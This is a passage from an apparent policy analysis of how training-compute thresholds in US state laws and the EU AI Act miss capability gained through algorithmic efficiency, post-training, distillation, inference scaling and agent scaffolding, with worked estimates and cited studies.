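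Early warning is a small advantage. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before pre-training begins that a model will pass the threshold. At that point the regulator learns that a large model is coming but has nothing to test yet.

### How efficiency moves the threshold

As training methods and data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If the amount falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that needs C₀ operations today will need the following amount after t years:

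C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. A model trained with that much compute would be below both the American and European thresholds.

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. More recent estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 estimate, Ho's includes post-training. At tenfold a year, the ability that took 10^26 operations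 would take 10^25, the European threshold, after one year and 10^23 after three.

Other researchers have reached very different numbers, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out any gain from better data, and finds a factor of about 1.6 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, whatever methods its developer used.

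| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years for an ability that took 10^26 | Time until it takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| Epoch AI (2024), rounded | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The larger numbers deserve caution. Ho warns that the data are sparse, because developers rarely disclose their compute and models soon reach the top score on most tests. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In experiments Ho describes, however, a transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If much of the measured progress comes from gains that appear only in very large runs, small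 developers will catch up more slowly than the table implies. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, which is Ho's lower bound, the compute needed for an ability that first took 10^26 operations would fall below the European threshold in a little over three years.

### Too broad and too narrow at once

A fixed threshold covers more models each year, because companies build larger ones and compute gets cheaper. Epoch expects 10^26, the scale of the largest model in 2025, to be the scale of an average notable model in 2030. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so their $70 million run would cost about $26 million after three years. As the price falls, the threshold gradually comes to cover smaller companies too. The revenue test in the American state laws exempts them only from the heavier duties.

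Over the same three years, models below the threshold gain the abilities that originally justified it. A regulator then has too many models to examine above the threshold and some worrying ones below it. Raising the threshold would leave out more of the worrying models, and lowering it would give the regulator even more models to examine.

Which problem matters more depends on the law's purpose. If legislators fear a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. A model doesn't become harmless because a better one exists, although it may become less dangerous if defences have improved in the meantime. If legislators mainly want to learn what the newest models can do, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Erben and colleagues choose the second aim and recommend raising the European threshold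 to 10^26, partly because officials can examine only so many models. They would lower it only as a last resort, and rely on other rules as older abilities spread. Their advice makes sense for a regulator that can designate models the threshold misses, but in a US state a higher threshold would exempt more models.

A law can avoid some of the rewriting by defining the threshold relative to the most advanced models. One version that Erben and colleagues discuss would set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that run was Grok 3's, at 4.6 × 10^26, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Epoch's list gives a training compute figure for 25 of its 33 models, and six of those would have exceeded the threshold. On Epoch's middle projection, about 11 new models in 2030 would come within a factor of ten of the largest run, while the total ever trained above 10^26 would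 exceed 200.

Relative thresholds also have drawbacks. A company planning a training run couldn't be sure whether the law would apply, since a rival's announcement might move the threshold. A leading laboratory could publicise a huge run to lift the threshold above its competitors, or keep one secret to keep the threshold low. A relative threshold also catches small, efficient models no better than a fixed one does. Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards having an expert body continually reassess the threshold.

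Another option is to compare abilities instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition would include an efficient model from a small laboratory, but the paper concedes that it could miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one field and scores poorly overall. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, a standard that rises as models improve, and then presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a fixed number of operations.

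### Thresholds that measure something else

Governor Newsom commissioned the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, compares four things a threshold could measure, with examples from other areas of law.

| What it measures | Possible AI threshold | Similar rule elsewhere | When the developer knows | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
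| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace safety rules exempt firms with up to 10 employees from some record-keeping | At any time | Leading AI companies can be small, and large firms may only be trying AI out |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Clean Air Act permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants | Before training, as an estimate | Ignores how people use the model, and needs frequent updates |
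| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US limit on lead in children's products | After training | Experts don't agree on which tests to trust |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Developers may not know, especially if anyone can download the model |

They generally advise measuring whatever the law is concerned with. A law meant to protect start-ups should use the size of the business, and one meant to prevent misuse should use dangerous abilities. Legislators then have to consider when developers can know the result of a measurement, how hard it is to make and whether outsiders can check it. Timing limits what a law can demand, because a developer that learns only after release that a law applies can't go back and follow its rules on training data.

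Bommasani and colleagues are less confident than Heim and Koessler that outsiders can verify training compute. They point out that outsiders can repeat a test of a model, while checking its training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. Each side assumes a different kind of access, since repeating a test requires access to the model and checking compute requires access to the data centre or its records.

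Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not rely on training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter. They also advise against generic measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works, and urge legislators to allow the measure itself to be replaced, as well as the threshold. SB 53, which California enacted three months later, combines compute with revenue, but neither measures what a model can do or how many people use it.

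## Post-training: capability added after the large training run

Post-training can improve a model far more than its share of the training compute suggests. Until about 2024, most language models took roughly a hundred times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train. Most frontier AI laws now include post-training in the compute total, but the total weights all operations equally, and an operation of post-training may add much more ability than one of pre-training.

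### How post-training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token procedure as pre-training, but on prompts paired with good answers. Developers often pay people to write both. For InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, OpenAI used about 13,000 such examples and went through them 16 times. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that this took about 0.1 percent as much compute as pre-training. So few examples can't teach a model much about the world. They mainly change what it writes by default, within the range of what it could already write.

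OpenAI then asked people to compare several answers to the same prompt. It trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences, and used that model's scores for reinforcement learning. This added about another 0.2 percent.

For some tasks a program can replace the human judges. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, usually with its reasoning, and the program gives each attempt a score r, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In a common version of the method, the computer then compares each score with the average for that problem:

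Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if the base model already succeeds occasionally. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't need anyone to write out a good solution, so the model can find methods that weren't in any example.

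DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used reinforcement learning of this kind for R1-Zero, an early version of the R1 model it released in January 2025. Over 8,000 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10 percent to 71 percent. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used one fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

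In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In one version, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. In a looser version, the student trains on text the teacher has written, which requires access to the teacher's answers but not to its probabilities. Developers want small models because they are cheap to run, but training a good one in the ordinary way takes many trillions of tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes distillation as a popular way to get the same performance at a lower training cost. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute.

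### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a coding test are not the same improvement. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues express both as extra training compute. They take a model trained with compute C, add some improvement and measure the new score. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach that score. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

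Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the test score as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results and found that most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Their review also covers software that runs a model as an agent and better prompts, neither of which changes the model's parameters.

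Their estimate for Orca, a small model from 2023, shows how the calculation works. Orca began as a model with 13 billion parameters, pre-trained on a trillion tokens:

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP

Orca's developers fine-tuned it on about six million detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, going through them four times. At about 1,000 tokens an answer, that took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2.5 percent of the pre-training compute. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed it was between 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That range is 4 to 24 times Orca's total, and they used its geometric midpoint, about 10, as their estimate of the gain.

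This result is rough, because ChatGPT's compute is a guess and the two models differed in design and data as well as in size. Other figures are harder to interpret. InstructGPT's gain was above 3,900 when human judges rated how well it followed instructions, which was what its reinforcement learning had rewarded. The gain was above 130 on a few other language tests, and there was none on many others. A gain can also be huge only because extra pre-training hardly helps with the task, which makes C′ enormous. Researchers tend to choose tests that suit their method. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that the gains from several techniques can simply be multiplied together.

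Even so, the estimates supported the 2023 warning that monitoring large training runs would miss later improvements that many more people could afford to make.

### Newer measurements

In 2025 Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter set out three issues for policies based on compute. Some uses of compute add more ability per operation than others. The usual totals may omit the compute developers use for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. A finished product's abilities depend on tools and run-time computation as well as training.

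Their main evidence on ability per operation compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model. o1 is a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 at its highest setting scored 77 percent and GPT-4o 48 percent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, the scores were 95 and 50 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

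The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because o1 also uses far more computation for each answer. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most of the recent improvement to longer reasoning at run time. The two explanations overlap, since reinforcement learning taught the models to use a long chain of reasoning well, but it would be wrong to credit the whole jump to training alone.

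Better evidence on what pre-training contributes came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal to use pre-training loss in limits on AI development. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures below come from a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and show the loss beside Anthropic's index of general capability. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the losses of Claude and GPT models aren't comparable.

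| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower (better) pre-training loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 had almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher. This fits SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, which says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. As with o1, part of the gain depends on longer reasoning at run time.

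Two estimates from 2025 express the effect in terms of compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance, though the factor is based on limited data and varies by test. OpenAI's Max Schwarzer gave a similar figure for GPT-5. According to TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), an early version missed OpenAI's internal targets, so the company rebuilt the post-training from scratch, and the gain was equivalent to about ten times more pre-training compute. Schwarzer was describing his own company's new product, so his figure is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

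### Why the advantage shrinks

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check gives the model one piece of information after it has written thousands of tokens, while pre-training corrects it at every token. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a poor use of compute, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues. The strong results from o1 and R1-Zero seem to contradict that, but reinforcement learning could be inefficient and still have given large returns if this was mainly because developers had done so little of it.

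Epoch AI found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Let P be the operations spent on pre-training and R those spent on post-training. Tripling pre-training costs an extra 2P operations and tripling post-training an extra 2R. If both bring the same improvement, then:

(Gain per operation of post-training) / (gain per operation of pre-training) = 2P / 2R = P / R

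When post-training uses a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, each of its operations is worth 100 pre-training operations. When it uses a fifth as much, as with R1-Zero, each is worth five, and when the two stages use equal compute, the advantage disappears. The real ratio depends on the task and the base model, and tripling may stop helping, but the calculation shows why an advantage measured in 2024 may not last.

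GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that, at the time, additional compute improved a model much more in post-training than in pre-training. In its example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training tasks, and competitors were releasing better coding models in the meantime. The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

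In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, post-training that began with one percent as much compute as pre-training would catch up in about ten months. Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within about a year, because by then tripling post-training compute would mean nearly tripling the whole training budget.

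There is little evidence of how large post-training's share of compute had become by 2026. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. Digital Applied concludes that post-training now takes more compute than pre-training at the leading laboratories too, but evidence from one specialised coding model isn't enough to establish that. Large developers rarely publish how they divide compute between the two stages. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, which Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor.

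*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a statement that accompanied Anthropic's loss figures. According to the statement, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Anthropic later clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post thinks the largest Claude models probably did exceed 10^26.

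Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore fall below the state laws' threshold even when their post-training is counted. Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer if any of its models is above the threshold, but the duties attached to releasing a frontier model don't apply to its models below it.

### What the laws count

Compute-based rules mostly do account for post-training when a model is above the threshold. The three state laws add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the large pre-training run, which omits little of the compute when post-training is a hundredth of the total, but about half when the two stages are equal. Kaplan also thinks limits based on pre-training loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which oaoage's summary says he considers potentially more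 dangerous.

In Europe, the rule was less clear at first. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute could capture what makes reasoning models capable, unless regulators interpreted it quite broadly. The European Commission did interpret it broadly in its July 2025 guidelines, under which providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and any that directly updates its parameters.

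| Use of compute | Counted towards the EU's 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
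| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find those 10. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied on synthetic data unusually heavily, it took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, even though OpenAI researchers credited reward models, along with a "universal verifier", for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

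The guidelines also define a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, even after release. Post-training by that provider therefore doesn't create a new model. A provider whose compute estimate starts below 10^25 must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if it later crosses that threshold. Above the threshold, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk continue throughout the model's life. The AI Act's recital mentions only computation "prior to deployment", so the Commission's instruction to keep monitoring goes somewhat further. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

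### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often fine-tune models that other companies made. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most of them take on no duties as providers of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

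Training the largest Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. By the 6ND formula, a company would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to reach that. InstructGPT's post-training used about 0.3 percent as much compute as its pre-training, roughly a hundredth of the one-third threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

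If a company doesn't know the original model's total training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a fixed number instead of a fraction of that total. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that modified the largest Llama without knowing its total would therefore become a provider at about a quarter of the compute required for a company that knew it. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10^23.

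A new provider's duties on documentation, copyright and training data cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, regulators presume that the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes.

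R1-Zero is a good test of that assumption. Its reinforcement learning used about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, which is below the one-third threshold. If another company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, the indicator would not have made it a provider, even though the model's score on the mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. The Commission could still argue that this was a significant change in capabilities, since the threshold is only an indication. Composer 1.5 would be far above one third, as would any model whose reinforcement learning used more compute than another company had used to pre-train it.

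### Equal operations and missing teachers

Including post-training operations in a model's compute total doesn't capture how much they improve the model. A model with 10^25 operations of pre-training and 10^23 of reasoning training has a total of 1.01 × 10^25, barely above the European threshold. If Epoch AI's tenfold estimate applies, it performs about as well as a model with older post-training and 10^26 operations of pre-training. That model's total is a little over 10^26, above both the European and American thresholds.

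The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. In the example, reasoning training adds 1 percent to the total, so a provider could leave it out by mistake and still report an acceptable figure.

A regulator might try to correct for this by giving post-training operations more weight, but no single weight would stay right. By the calculation above, one post-training operation is worth 100 pre-training operations when post-training is tiny, but only one when the two stages are equal. Epoch AI similarly argues that regulators could keep up by occasionally changing the compute threshold if only pre-training methods were improving, but that this is harder when the mix of methods changes, because nobody yet understands well how the methods combine. If post-training grows to half of all training compute, a plain sum will understate its contribution less than it did in 2024.

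Distillation leaves a larger discrepancy. Orca's own training took about 8 × 10^22 operations, roughly 0.4 percent of the approximately 2 × 10^25 used to train GPT-4, one of its teachers. The European rule on synthetic data would also count the compute used to write the six million answers. At two operations per parameter per token, a teacher with 300 billion active parameters would need about 3.6 × 10^21 operations to write them, which would raise Orca's total by less than 5 percent. The state laws have no provision for teachers either, now that New York has dropped its clause on distilled models. Distillation is common. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on other companies' models as one of three ways laboratories with less compute keep up.

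Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would overcorrect. A tiny model distilled from a teacher trained with 10^26 operations would cross every current threshold, although it could do only a fraction of what the teacher can. Every student of the same teacher would have the same large total, whether it had learned from a thousand answers or a billion. When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer often wouldn't know how much compute the teacher took. Davidson and colleagues note that distillation can't improve the largest models, because it needs a better model to learn from. It can still bring many smaller models close to the frontier, and neither way of counting compute shows how close they are.

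## Scaffolding and inference compute: capability added when a model runs

The same trained model can succeed or fail at a task depending on how someone runs it. They can use more computation on each answer, which researchers call inference scaling, or build a better scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools, memory and other copies of itself. Neither changes the model's parameters or adds to the training compute counted under frontier AI laws. The two often go together, because an agent that uses tools also writes more text, but researchers can test one while holding the other fixed.

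### More computation for each answer

Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, so the computation behind an answer grows with its length:

Inference compute ≈ 2NT

N is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as many to write a million.

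One way to spend the extra computation is on longer reasoning, in which the model works through intermediate steps and can go back to correct mistakes. Reinforcement learning has taught recent models to do this well. Another is to let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

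If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the chance is usually lower, and if the model has no chance of solving the problem on any single attempt, more attempts won't help.

Developers then need a way to pick the right answer from the hundred. A program can check a formal proof or run code against tests. Without such a check, developers can use another model to judge the answers or take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Self-consistency would probably fail here because only about two of the hundred answers are right.

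In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured these effects with one simple scaffold. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five sets of tasks. They raised the usual token limit, summarised earlier work when it grew too long for the model to read, and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct.

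| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
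| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the limits were already generous. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any submitted answer was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one. A user who had to pick a single answer would do worse on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a reliable check.

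Extra computation can even lower an agent's success rate. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* reports that agents given eight times the budget for considering plans and actions succeeded on 80.6 percent of one set of web tasks, down from 83.3 percent.

### Scaffolds and teams of agents

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is ordinary software that reads that text, carries out any action specified in it, such as a web search or a computer command, and runs the model again with the result added to its input. This loop turns the model into an agent. The scaffold may also save notes for later, divide a job into parts, or run several copies of the model in different roles. A small team can write a scaffold without training a model.

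Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. One alternated between reasoning and acting, one wrote a complete plan before acting, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Five models each attempted every question three times with each scaffold. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between the best scaffold and the worst. That figure excludes attempts interrupted by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the way the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the whole gap. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points.

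Coding tests show differences of a similar size. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. A better model can matter more than a better scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports GPT-4o scores from 23.2 to 38.8 percent on a related test, depending on the scaffold. With the same scaffold, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0 to 73.2 percent.

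None of these comparisons gave every scaffold the same amount of computation, so the better scaffolds may have scored higher partly because they ran the model for longer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by giving single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, a relative change equivalent to a rise from 30 to about 54 percent. On a planning task, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent.

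Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can work on separately. In the planning task, each step depended on earlier ones, so the agents had to use some of their fixed budget to keep each other informed. Adding agents also tended to lower the score when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. The 45 percent figure is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only 37 percent of the variation in results.

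Studies that favour teams of agents have rarely compared them with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites evidence that taking the most common of several answers often beats a debate between agents when both use the same number of tokens. Teams do have the advantage that many agents can work at the same time, which an equal token budget does not account for.

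### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that it doesn't. Under a smooth outside force, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. A system of about 10,000 agents, working in parallel and exchanging messages, found the proof in 88 hours.

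Two illustrative assumptions give an idea of the computation involved. Suppose that each agent wrote 50 tokens a second throughout, and that each token took 2 × 10^11 operations, as it would in a model with 100 billion active parameters. There are 316,800 seconds in 88 hours, so:

10,000 × 50 × 316,800 ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 tokens

(1.6 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is about 0.03 percent of 10^26, the threshold in US state laws. OpenAI reports that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 per second per agent, which lowers the estimate to 2.6 × 10^22. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second would have needed about 82 years to write that much.

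This estimate leaves out the computation agents used to read messages and documents. If they read ten tokens for every one they wrote, and the model was ten times larger than assumed, the run would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, still 3 percent of the threshold. The run's cost gives a second estimate. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put it at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed for training, $70 million for 10^26 operations, $3 million would buy about 4 × 10^24 operations. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training, so the run probably used fewer.

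None of the laws counts these operations, because they didn't train a model. If OpenAI later trained a model on the agents' unpublished work, the European rule on synthetic data would count these operations towards that model's total.

The run was not a controlled test of inference scaling. The agents used an internal model, still in training, that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than its GPT-6 Astra, and staff switched the agents to a newer version partway through. Staff also moved agents from other problems, gave them the solution to a related problem that nearly 100 agents had solved in about 50 hours, and passed useful ideas between groups. The proof builds on a strategy that mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The run shows how much a very capable model can achieve with a tiny fraction of the computation that a large training run uses. Nobody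 has shown that a model below the threshold could have found the same proof.

### What Ord expects for thresholds, misuse and cost

Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has made the most detailed case that inference scaling changes AI policy, first in a paper from early 2025 and then in an October 2025 technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. Where the two differ, Ord has revised his view.

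Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 operations is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. The model should then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be far below every current threshold, but it would be as capable as a model above them all. Ord's 2025 GovAI report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, replaces the 0.7 with a range in which ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. That puts the same model between about 10^26 and 10^28. The report adds that gains often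 level off after a few orders of magnitude, and a factor of 10,000 may be beyond that point.

In the first paper, Ord expected inference scaling to stop training thresholds from working. He saw no easy fix, because a threshold that included inference would depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself. He suggested a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training prepares them for long inference, but conceded that this would complicate the rules.

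By October, Ord thought that inference scaling complicates thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean governments should abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute benefit from extra inference too, so they are still likely to be the most capable. He asks regulators to judge a model's risk by what it can do with a large inference budget. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, already requires them to take inference compute into account, even though the EU's compute threshold doesn't count it. New York's duties also covered inference until the March 2026 amendments.

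Ord changed his mind more about misuse. The early paper argues that inference scaling makes stolen and freely downloadable models less dangerous, since whoever runs them must pay for the computation. The GovAI report keeps this argument for large-scale use but makes an exception for someone who needs help with only a few tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons. For that person, inference scaling makes more models good enough.

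Cost offers little protection in such cases, as the figures in the report's appendix show. A typical large model is trained on about 10^13 tokens and writes about 1,000 tokens in an answer. Using 100,000 times the usual compute on one question means generating 10^8 tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the number used in training. A generated token takes about a third as many operations as a training token, so the question would use roughly 1/300,000 of the pre-training compute. An attacker with one question might be able to afford this, though a company that answers billions of questions couldn't afford it for each one.

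A would-be attacker may still lack a way to check the answers. Ord notes that extra inference helps most where someone can verify a solution objectively, as in mathematics and programming. A program can confirm that an attack on software works, but not that a recipe for a pathogen does. The exception is therefore likely to matter sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

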